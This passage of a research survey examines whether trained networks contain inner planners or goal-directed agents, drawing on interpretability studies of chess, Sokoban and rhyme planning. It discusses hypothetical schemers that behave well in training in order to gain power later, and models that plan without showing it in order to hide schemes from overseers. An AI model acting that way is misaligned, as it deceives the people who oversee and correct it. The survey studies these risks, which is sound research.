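The length of a rule's description is a poor guide to whether training will find it. An inner planner might be short to describe but almost impossible for training to reach, or long to describe but easy to reach. This weakens the argument that a preference for short descriptions leads to search. Davis's expectation that no agent will form remains a guess, as he said it was.

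### Does a trained model pursue its reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) makes a point about reinforcement learning much like Davis's. Many people assumed that a very capable model trained by reward would come to seek reward for its own sake. Turner's test is whether the model would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

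Suppose someone trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin, pressing a reward button each time it succeeds. Each press strengthens the computations that led to success, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. A later, smarter version may understand what the button does, but Turner sees no particular reason for it to seize the button, because training has been strengthening computations about rubbish. Turner describes reward as a chisel that shapes the network, and thinks something similar is true of the loss.

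Turner argues that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always comes with it. If the only red object in training marks the goal, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. As with the red doors, all three fit the data equally well. This is Turner's reply to the objection that training selects for models that get a lot of reward, and that reward-seekers should do best at this.

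Turner expects capable trained models to care about something, such as rubbish ending up in bins. The essay rejects only the inference that a model pursues reward because it was trained with reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes that Gwern disagrees and thinks models pursue reward under a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner later limited the essay to one family of methods, and it does not analyse language models. They are a harder case for the argument because they are trained on a lot of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already contain computations about reward that it could strengthen.

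### Counting the possible goals

If a model has a goal but the training signal doesn't determine which one, we could try to predict it by counting the possible goals. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines an argument of this kind about "schemers", models that perform well in training as a way of gaining power later. A model that performs well for other reasons needs a fairly specific goal, such as collecting the gold coins that training rewards. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, including paperclips, staples or happiness, since doing well in training might help with all of them. On this argument, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer.

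*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) states that such arguments hold only if there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Most arrangements of car parts are not cars, yet factories routinely produce cars. Carlsmith doubts the strict form of the argument for this reason. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that tells us little about where Bob ate unless we know which food he likes. Or suppose there are 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal. If each training step can halve the number of remaining candidates, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

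Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously until someone gives a good reason to dismiss it. He estimates the chance of a schemer at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model that is already coherently goal-directed and understands its own situation. This estimate assumes that the fitted function is an agent, and we can't find out whether it has goals by counting the goals it might have.

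Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody that wrongly predicts that trained networks won't generalise. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that merely memorises its training examples can give any output on other inputs. The parody concludes that training should produce a memoriser, because there are more of them. In one of their examples, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems, even though practically every function that fits those problems is useless on the other 99,999,008, each of which has 19,999 possible answers.

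Some networks fit their training data but fail on new data, though ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately produced classifiers that were nearly perfect on the training data but less than 53% accurate on new data, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training ended at nearby points in parameter space, but with 98.5% accuracy on new data.

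Belrose and Pope reject two premises. The first is the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when we know of no reason to favour one. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. It works well when applied to the six faces of a die, but when applied to every angle at which a die could come to rest, it predicts that dice will often balance on a corner.

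The corridor is a small example of this. Sixteen cases were missing from its training data, so 2^16 = 65,536 different tables of moves fit the data, and only one of them is correct in every case. Gradient descent did not choose among them at random. With that formula and that starting point, it gives "go right" every time. That move was wrong in ten of the sixteen cases, so rejecting an argument based on the number of possible tables doesn't make the outcome good.

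The second premise is that a model stores its goal separately from everything else, so training could give it any one of many goals. Belrose and Pope think networks learn a collection of habits triggered by context, and that "goal" is a label people apply to some patterns of behaviour. They argue that even an explicit inner objective need not become the system's goal. In their example, a hospital system uses a language model to generate many treatment plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit and picks the plan with the lowest risk. Given enough plans, it would find ones that wrongly score as low-risk, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's managers. Patients would suffer, as in the best-of-n fraud case, but because of scoring errors rather than a campaign to prevent lawsuits. They estimate the chance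 of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

In the discussion of that essay, Hubinger and others agreed that functions are not equally likely and defended a corrected count that weights them by simplicity. Suppose every model is a program of 20 bits. A behaviour that needs only 10 of the bits leaves the other 10 free, so 1,024 programs produce it, while a behaviour that needs 15 leaves 5 free, so only 32 programs do. The rule for addition is short, whereas a program that stores 992 answers and does something else on all other inputs is long. This weighted count predicts that networks will generalise, so the parody fails.

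One commenter then applied the weighted count to goals. "Pursue whatever is written here" is a short specification, but very few of the things that could be written there are what people want. If the model is capable enough, it will see that behaving well in training serves its goal, whatever that goal is. Good and bad goals will then produce the same behavior in training, so training can't select between them.

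This reasoning depends on training favouring short descriptions, but training may also favour quick computations. Before it does a task, a schemer has to work out that behaving well will serve its goal. In a rough calculation, Carlsmith supposes that this takes ten of the 10,000 steps of computation available to a network, or 0.1%. A simpler goal would save at most a millionth of the network's parameters. He guesses that the extra computation matters more than the saved parameters, which would be a reason to expect fewer schemers.

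The CoinRun results seem to favour critics of the counting argument. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of the training levels, the player mostly learned to go for the coin, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels. A defender of the argument can reply that a CoinRun player is far too simple to scheme, so the experiment could not test for scheming. The two sides disagree about which functions gradient descent tends to find, and counting the functions that fit the data cannot settle that.

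### Agents inside a perfect predictor

Some of the early thinking about hidden agents concerned Solomonoff prediction, an idealised method of predicting data. It starts with every possible program and halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. It then discards programs whose output contradicts the data so far, and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights. No computer can carry this out in full, but it is a popular model of perfect inductive reasoning.

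*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that agents could steer even this predictor. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws. In a hospitable universe, beings with preferences might evolve and gradually gain control of most of it. The program also has to specify which part of the universe to read as output, such as a single cell of a grid. If the beings guessed that someone was using their universe to make predictions, they could make the output accurate for a long time and then distort a prediction that mattered. The predictor itself never has a goal. It gives weight to programs that have predicted well, including the one that simulates these beings.

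It is doubtful whether the inhabitants could do this. Reading a cell leaves no trace in their universe, so they can't observe which part is the output or how the program encodes it. Christiano suggests that they could find the simplest ways to read output from their universe and try to control the places that would be read. But a program that turns a mark in the chosen cell into a 1 may be no simpler than one that turns it into a 0, in which case they wouldn't know which they were outputting.

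Belrose and Pope object that neural networks look nothing like Solomonoff prediction, and a network with a fixed number of layers can't simulate the history of a universe. The argument from Solomonoff prediction therefore gives little reason to expect agents in any existing model. It is more relevant to proposals that use an ideal Bayesian predictor as their standard of safety, because the predictor's safety depends on which hypotheses it includes.

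### What a capable policy must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proves a theorem about what any sufficiently capable policy must contain, however it was trained. The theorem covers policies that receive a goal along with their observations, much as a chatbot receives an instruction. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and laws that never change, that every state can eventually lead to every other, and that the policy can see the current state in full.

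A goal is a chain of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several chains. Its depth, n, is the length of the longest chain. A policy with failure rate δ achieves every goal up to depth n at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible policy would. Anyone who can give such a policy goals and watch its choices can work out approximately how the environment behaves.

The method offers the policy bets. Suppose the corridor's floor is slippery, so an attempt to step right from square 2 succeeds with an unknown probability p. The policy gets a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can move left first and then succeed in at most k of ten attempts at the step from square 2, or it can move right first and then succeed in more than k of them. A capable policy chooses the more likely alternative, so its first move shows which one that is.

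We then repeat the question for different values of k. If p is 0.8, the chance of at most seven successes is 32% and the chance of at most eight is 62%, so the best policy bets on "more than k" up to k = 7 and on "at most k" from k = 8. The switch at eight out of ten gives an estimate of 0.8 for p. A policy with a failure rate of 50% can make the wrong bet at k = 8, because that bet wins 38% of the time, which is more than half of 62%. Any other wrong bet would win too rarely, so the estimate is either 0.8 or 0.9.

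In general, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With p = 0.8 and a failure rate of 50%, this limit is 0.08 for goals of depth 101 and 0.008 for goals of depth 10,001. Even a policy that fails often must contain accurate information about its environment if it copes reasonably well with very long tasks. The result does not extend to policies that pursue only goals for the next step, which Richens and colleagues prove can be optimal without revealing anything about these probabilities.

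The paper also tests the method on agents trained in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to policies that act partly at random and to environments that the policy can only partly observe. For random policies, the failure rate has to be below 50%. Some such limit is necessary because a policy could choose between the two alternatives in each bet by tossing a coin. It would win half the time, and no policy can win more than 100% of the time, so its failure rate would never be above 50%, even though its choices reveal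 nothing. Cifuentes also shows that a policy needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

None of this shows that the policy has goals of its own. In the theorem, someone else supplies every goal, and the policy would also pursue the opposite goal if given it. A satnav similarly contains a map but has no destination until a driver enters one.

A policy can also contain a world model in this sense without doing any planning. An enormous lookup table would satisfy the theorem's conditions, and one could use the same bets to extract the probabilities from it, although it does no planning. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that a world model exists in the policy, not that the policy plans with it.

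The theorem makes it unlikely that a system could follow long and varied instructions without any information about the consequences of its actions. Once someone has extracted the world model, they can use it to plan for any well-defined goal in that environment, including goals that nobody trained the policy on. This is stronger evidence for Davis's expectation that people will build agents out of fitted functions than for the idea that a fitted function already contains an agent.

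## Do trained networks plan ahead internally?

A planner and a one-line rule made the same moves in the corridor, so a network's outputs alone may not show whether it plans. Researchers can also examine its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Anyone with a copy of the network can read or change these numbers. If a chess network chooses its next move by working out later ones, its activations should contain information about those later moves, and altering that information should change the next move.

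### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small function fitted to predict some fact from a network's activations. To test whether a chess network has information about the move it will make two turns from now, a researcher records the activations and the later move for thousands of positions, then fits a simple classifier to predict the move from the activations. If the classifier also predicts the later move in new positions, the activations contain the information. A powerful classifier might work out the move by itself, so researchers keep probes simple. They also fit the same probe to the raw input, or to the activations of a network with random parameters, and check that it does much worse.

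A network may contain information that it doesn't use. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, although writing the sequence takes no planning.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in a particular activation. The researcher runs the network on two slightly different inputs, such as a chess position and the same position with one pawn moved, then runs it on the original position again with that activation replaced by its value from the altered position. If the output changes a lot, the network was using whatever information the activation carried. Two related methods are ablation, which sets an activation to zero, and steering, which adds chosen numbers to the activations to push the output toward a particular result.

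### A chess network that looks ahead

The chess program Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaZero, combines a network with a search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that proposes moves, without the search. This network is similar in design and strength to the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so a researcher can examine or overwrite what it has computed for a single square.

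Many chess positions need no look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 puzzles with one winning move each and discarded those that a smaller network could solve or that Leela got wrong. This left about 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move.

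For the patching experiment, the researchers slightly altered each puzzle in a way that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then overwrote the activations for one square at a time. In layer 10, overwriting the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Overwriting the most influential of the remaining squares, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, cut the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to 37%.

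The researchers also found parts of the network that seem to carry this information. An attention head is a component that copies information from one position to another, and Leela has 360 of them. One head in layer 12 often copies from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first. A single number sets the strength of that connection, and the network has about 1.5 million such numbers. Setting this one to zero cut the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the movement of a particular piece. A "knight head", for example, connects squares a knight's move apart. In puzzles with longer solutions, Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the third move's landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, which suggests that the network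 computes what the piece would do once it got there.

A probe could also find the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of Leela. Together with the patching, this is strong evidence that Leela's first move depends on the third move, although the probe result alone would show only that the later move is present in the activations.

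The evidence comes only from positions that the researchers selected for being hard. In 83% of these positions, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects are weaker when the reply lands elsewhere. The experiments also follow a single line of play, whereas planning involves comparing several.

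Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked in the same network for longer lines and for comparisons between lines. Cruz found traces of the fifth and seventh moves of the winning line, counting both players' moves. The probe for the seventh move was not very accurate, but it did better than on a random network. The head in layer 12 was most important when the opponent captured on the first move's square and when checkmate was near, while a different head was more active in longer lines without a checkmate. If the first three moves all landed on different squares, no single head had much effect.

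To test whether Leela compares lines of play, Cruz used 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves, to which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities. Disturbing the square for the *third* move of one line often made Leela favour the *first* move of the other, as one would expect if the network was comparing the two lines. Cruz still concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The results depend on the type of position, which suggests a collection of look-ahead tricks for familiar tactics. But the head in layer 12 seems to respond to the same pattern of squares whether it comes early or late in the line, so at least some of the mechanism is general.

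Hubinger and colleagues guessed that a network trained to play chess well would have to learn something like a tree search, and these results partly support that guess. But this version of Leela's network had a planner to copy, because it learned from the results of searches that an earlier version had run, much as the network of Ruoss and colleagues learned from Stockfish.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

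Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned the puzzle game Sokoban by reinforcement learning, with no planner to copy. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the level impossible to solve.

The network is "model-free", which means that its programmers gave it neither a world model nor a search. It does have a memory, which it updates three times before each move. Bush and colleagues say that such a system plans if it meets three criteria:

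- It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
- It evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences.
- The plans influence what it does.

To look for plans, the researchers used probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, if either ever happened. The network's memory has the same layout as the grid, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. A probe given only the 32 numbers for one square predicted both directions far better than a probe given the board itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets, though often with a flaw such as a missing arrow.

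The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mostly from examples. In one, the arrows first showed an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then changed to a longer route that worked. The researchers also made the player stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra memory updates. Over these updates, the arrows became more accurate predictions of what the player later did. The network also solved more levels when it had extra time, which would help little if it relied on a fixed set of reflexes. This benefit appeared during training at about the same time as the arrows became readable.

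To test the third criterion, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers then took the numbers that the probe had learned to associate with "never" and added them to the network's memory for squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the numbers for the correct direction. They counted the intervention as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random numbers of similar size.

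| Layer steered | Player takes the long route | With random numbers | Box takes the long route | With random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random numbers sometimes worked too, with wide variation between trials, but the probe's numbers worked much more often. The arrows also changed to show the new route, so the intervention seems to have changed the plan and not just the next step.

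The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. This resembles bidirectional search, which can greatly reduce the number of routes to consider. With three choices at each of ten steps, searching from one end involves 3^10 = 59,049 routes. Searching five steps from each end involves 2 × 3^5 = 486, plus the work of matching them up.

The second criterion has the weakest support, because it relies on examples that somebody had to pick and interpret. The network's memory is also unusually well suited to a game on a grid, although Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a more ordinary kind of network too. Still, this is good evidence that training on reward can produce a planner without anyone programming a search. The network comes close to being a mesa-optimiser, but its routes end where the reward is, so there is no sign of a mesa-objective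 that differs from its training objective.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku begins selecting a rhyme before it reaches the end of a line of verse, even though it writes one token at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace how the model produced this line, they built a replacement for parts of it out of 30 million "features", many of which become active for a recognisable concept, such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, the token that ends the first line, before the model had written any of the second. The "rabbit"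 features also made the word "like" more probable, which set up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead.

In 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the newline, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. It often wrote a sentence that fit the word, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green." When they tried such an intervention at different positions in the carrot poem, it had an effect only at the newline.

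The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or their tool missed some of the plans. The method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the same model because its parameters are private.

### How many language models plan their rhymes?

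Three 2026 studies of models whose parameters anyone can download appear to reach three different conclusions about whether such models plan ahead. In forward planning, a model represents a later word or rhyme early on, and this representation causes that word or rhyme to appear. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the later word or rhyme.

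Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, report both kinds in all 23 models they tested, which ranged from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations as it read a new line ending in the "sick" sound. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. The words before the rhyme also changed. After a first line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "light" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

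Maar and colleagues then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. The remaining text had no sign that the word should rhyme, yet every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the words before the gap must have made such a word more likely. Lines written under steering made words with the new rhyme about as likely, so the subject of the first line probably doesn't explain the result.

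Hanna and Ameisen tested five sizes of the Qwen-3 model, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, and found that planning emerges as the model gets larger. They count something as planning only if one internal representation causes both a later word and the text that prepares for it. A model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, but this doesn't count as planning because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

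The simplest test requires planning only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", but only because the word after it will be "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the largest model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Features for the planned word were active before the article, and setting them to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, even in the middle-sized models that often failed, so those models had the beginnings of the same mechanism.

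In couplets, by contrast, steering the features for a rhyme changed the rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the rest of the line didn't adapt to it. With steering, a model was no more likely to reach the new rhyme from a line written for that rhyme than from the original line. Qwen-3 seems to write most of the line with little planning and, near the end, to retrieve the sound it needs from the first line. In a small minority of couplets, the largest model did appear to plan a short phrase, such as "in the night".

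Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested where in the text a model stores information about an upcoming rhyme and whether it uses the information stored there. They studied 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes at the newline could predict the rhyme word, and did so better in larger models. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui patched activations, copying those at the newline from a run on a line ending in "fear" into a run on the same line ending in "fright". They did this for five pairs of words and counted how often the next line used the copied rhyme.

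Only Gemma-3-27B responded clearly to patching the newline. At layer 33 of 62, it switched to the copied rhyme at a rate of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.78). The rate was close to zero in the other 13 models, even where the probe worked well, and those models kept using the last word of the first line. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word stopped working at around layer 30, just as patching the newline began to work. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the last word to the newline. These results come from only five pairs of words, but steering with far more data showed the same pattern.

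| Study | Models | What counts as planning | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23, up to 32 billion parameters | Steering changes the rhyme, and the line leads up to the rhyme more often than chance | All 23 models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | 5, up to 14 billion | One representation causes both the rhyme and a line that prepares for it | Larger models change the rhyme but seldom prepare for it |
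| Ma and Rui | 14, up to 70 billion | Patching the newline changes the rhyme | Gemma-3-27B only |

Much of the disagreement comes from where the researchers intervened. The last word of the first line determines the rhyme even for a model that doesn't plan and looks back only when choosing its final word. Changing the activations there is rather like editing "fright" to "fear" in the prompt, so it should change the rhyme in any model that can rhyme. The newline is more informative, because the model has read the rhyme word but hasn't begun its own line. At the newline, Maar and colleagues found a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui agree about Gemma3 27B but did not test Gemma2 9B.

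The two studies differ on backward planning, but their tests were not equally demanding. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line leads up to its rhyme more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen steered the model towards a new rhyme and tested whether a line written for that rhyme leads up to it better than a line written for another one. A modest effect could show up in the first test but not in the second. Hanna and Ameisen also steered only the rhyme features found by a simple rule, which missed many, whereas the averages used by Maar and colleagues include everything that distinguishes the two groups of lines. The safest conclusion seems to be that many models prepare a little for their rhymes but few choose one before starting the line.

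Very small models may not choose a rhyme until just before they write it. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) applies a method like that of Lindsey and colleagues to models with 1 billion and 2 billion parameters. In one example, injecting the feature for "around" raised the probability of that word from almost nothing to 46%, but only when it was injected at the final token of the prompt, just before the rhyme word. An effect that late shows the model choosing its next word and provides little evidence about planning. The paper's July revision reports that the newline has no causal effect in these models. Jacopin also tried six simpler methods on the larger model, including a form of steering, and none redirected the rhyme. Maar and colleagues succeeded with steering in models of similar size but used different prompts, so a negative result from one method is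 weak evidence that a model has no plan.

### Looking further ahead than a line

A couplet tests planning over about eight words. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for planning over whole stories in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. Four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 2,000 stories. Another language model marked 23,355 important events in them and labelled each by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the world of the story.

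Probes of a story-writing model's activations could predict the types of at least the next four events better than overall frequencies could. But a reader can also guess from the text what is coming, such as a confrontation in a detective story. The researchers therefore fitted other predictors to the text written so far, without the activations. The probes reliably beat these predictors only for the next event. Beyond that, the activations may contain nothing about the future that a careful reader couldn't infer from the text.

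Jung and colleagues also tried to steer two of the models towards or away from events that change relationships. This worked in OLMo 3.1 at high strengths, with some loss of quality, but not in Gemma 4 under the settings they tried, even though the probes had been most accurate on that model. As with the rhymes, researchers could not always change a future event by altering the activations that let them predict it.

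### An optimiser that isn't an agent

Some networks appear to run a different kind of optimisation, fitting a small model to the data in their input. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) studied this by training transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next item in artificial sequences, each with its own hidden rule.

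In a simple version, a sequence begins 8, 4, 2 and each number is w times the one before. Because w differs from one sequence to the next, training can't store it in the network's parameters, and the network has to work it out from the sequence. It could do this by gradient descent, starting from a guess of w = 0 and using half the squared error, summed over the known steps, as the loss. Raising the guess from 0 initially lowers the loss at a rate of 8 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 40. A step of 1/80 times that rate moves the guess to 0.5, so the network correctly predicts that the next number is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

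An attention head can get the same answer without writing down w. It multiplies each earlier number, the one before it and the current number together, adds up the results and scales the total:

(4 × 8 × 2 + 2 × 4 × 2) / 80 = 1.

von Oswald and colleagues proved that a simplified attention layer can carry out such a step exactly, and that several layers can come closer to the best possible fit. They then examined trained transformers and found signs of the same method. For instance, the early layers had learned to combine each item with the one before it, which the calculation requires. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) adds a proof that training leads a simplified one-layer transformer to one step of gradient descent, provided that the data meet a certain condition.

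The researchers call the inner procedure a mesa-optimiser. The name is reasonable, because nobody programmed the procedure and it improves a score other than the training loss, namely how well a small model fits the current sequence. But it outputs a value for w, not an action, and nothing outside the sequence affects its score. A network can therefore contain a real optimiser that, like the hand-fitted line, has no goals about the world.

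### From plans to goals

The chess and Sokoban results answer one part of the dispute about inner agents by showing that a function fitted to data can compute something very like a plan without anyone building the search by hand. Larger and newer language models probably plan further ahead than the ones in these experiments. The measures of planning mostly rose with size, and Hanna and Ameisen point out that ordinary training on text puts little pressure on a model to plan. Even if the model would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies the correct "an" and the model continues from there. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, so planning should help more. Hanna and Ameisen want researchers to monitor how well models plan, because a model that plans well without writing its plans down could hide a scheme from people who read its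 output.

But a plan needs only a temporary target. In the couplet, the first line sets the target, which no longer matters once the second line ends. When Lindsey and colleagues injected "green", the model usually wrote a line that ended in "green" and showed no sign of trying to return to the word it would otherwise have chosen. The Sokoban network took the long route when the researchers altered its plan, and its targets were squares on a grid. Leela's look-ahead concerns a chess position, and the network outputs only moves and an estimate of who will win.

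A lasting goal about the world would have to guide a system's outputs across many situations, including some where it is prompted to do something else. None of these experiments tested for such a goal, so they are not evidence that language models have or lack one. The researchers looked for a known target, such as a rhyme or a winning move, where they expected to find it in the network. If a model had a hidden goal, nobody would know in advance which target to look for.

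## How can one tell whether a system is pursuing a goal?

One can ask whether assuming that a system has a goal helps to predict its behaviour, instead of searching for a goal inside the network.

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what it is made of. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its designers intended, so we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. People predict each other this way all the time, and it also works on a chess computer, which won't take your knight if it would lose a rook by doing so.

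Dennett holds that any system this strategy predicts reliably and in great detail really does have beliefs. He thinks that whether a system has beliefs is an objective fact, but one we can detect only by adopting the strategy and seeing how well it works. The strategy also has some success with thermostats and even with lightning, which an electrician once told him always wants to find the best way to ground. So a few correct predictions can't show that something has a goal worth worrying about.

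### Every behaviour maximises something

Economists describe goals with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. Results known as coherence arguments seem to show that capable systems will have one. Suppose someone will pay a penny for each of three swaps: tea for coffee, coffee for cocoa, and cocoa for tea. After all three, they have the tea they started with and three fewer pennies. An agent whose choices never lead to such losses behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. This may seem to imply that advanced AI systems, which presumably won't waste resources like this, will pursue goals.

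Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out the gap in this argument in 2018. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because there is always a utility function that ranks that history above all others. The "go right" rule in the corridor maximises the number of times it tries to step right, and a stone maximises lying still. Knowing that a system maximises some utility function therefore doesn't help us predict what it will do.

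Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence arguments still imply a pressure towards goals, even if they don't logically require them. Training that scores outcomes could supply this pressure, since a system that keeps undoing its own progress will usually score badly. That is a reason to expect some systems to have goals, but it doesn't help anyone recognise which ones do. A test for goals has to rule out utility functions made to fit the behaviour after the fact.

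### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A "device" explanation states directly how the system responds to its inputs. An "agent" explanation names a goal and predicts that the system will pursue it, perhaps with some mistakes. Each explanation assigns a probability to the system's observed actions. If the two kinds are equally likely before the actions are observed, the odds between them afterwards are the ratio of these probabilities, by Bayes' rule.

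Physics explains a falling stone better than a desire to reach the ground does, because with the desire we would still have to explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The case for the agent explanation is strong for the network that suggests moves in AlphaGo, even without the search, because a direct description would be a huge list of parameters, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes six words.

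To test the method, the researchers moved a triangle around a small maze with four coloured balloons. The device explanations were rules that pick the next move from the last move and the kind of square ahead. There are about 280 trillion such rules, not counting random deviations from them. Under the agent explanations, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of error. The odds below follow from the probabilities they reported.

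| Path | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and few simple rules would have led to it. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, although one could describe it as wanting to avoid walls.

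This method can avoid the triviality problem by assigning lower prior probability to more complex explanations. A utility function that rewards one exact history takes about as long to write down as the history itself, so it has no advantage over a device explanation. The problem couldn't arise in the maze because the researchers allowed only four goals. However, the answer depends on which explanations the observer considers and how likely each seemed beforehand. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call their definition of agency relative for this reason.

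### Would it act differently if the world did?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this approach. If a system makes only a single choice between two options, its behaviour is so simple that naming a goal can't shorten the description. The method also considers only what the system actually does, so it might count a rock as an agent because it happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe.

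"Discovering Agents" proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock stuck in a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

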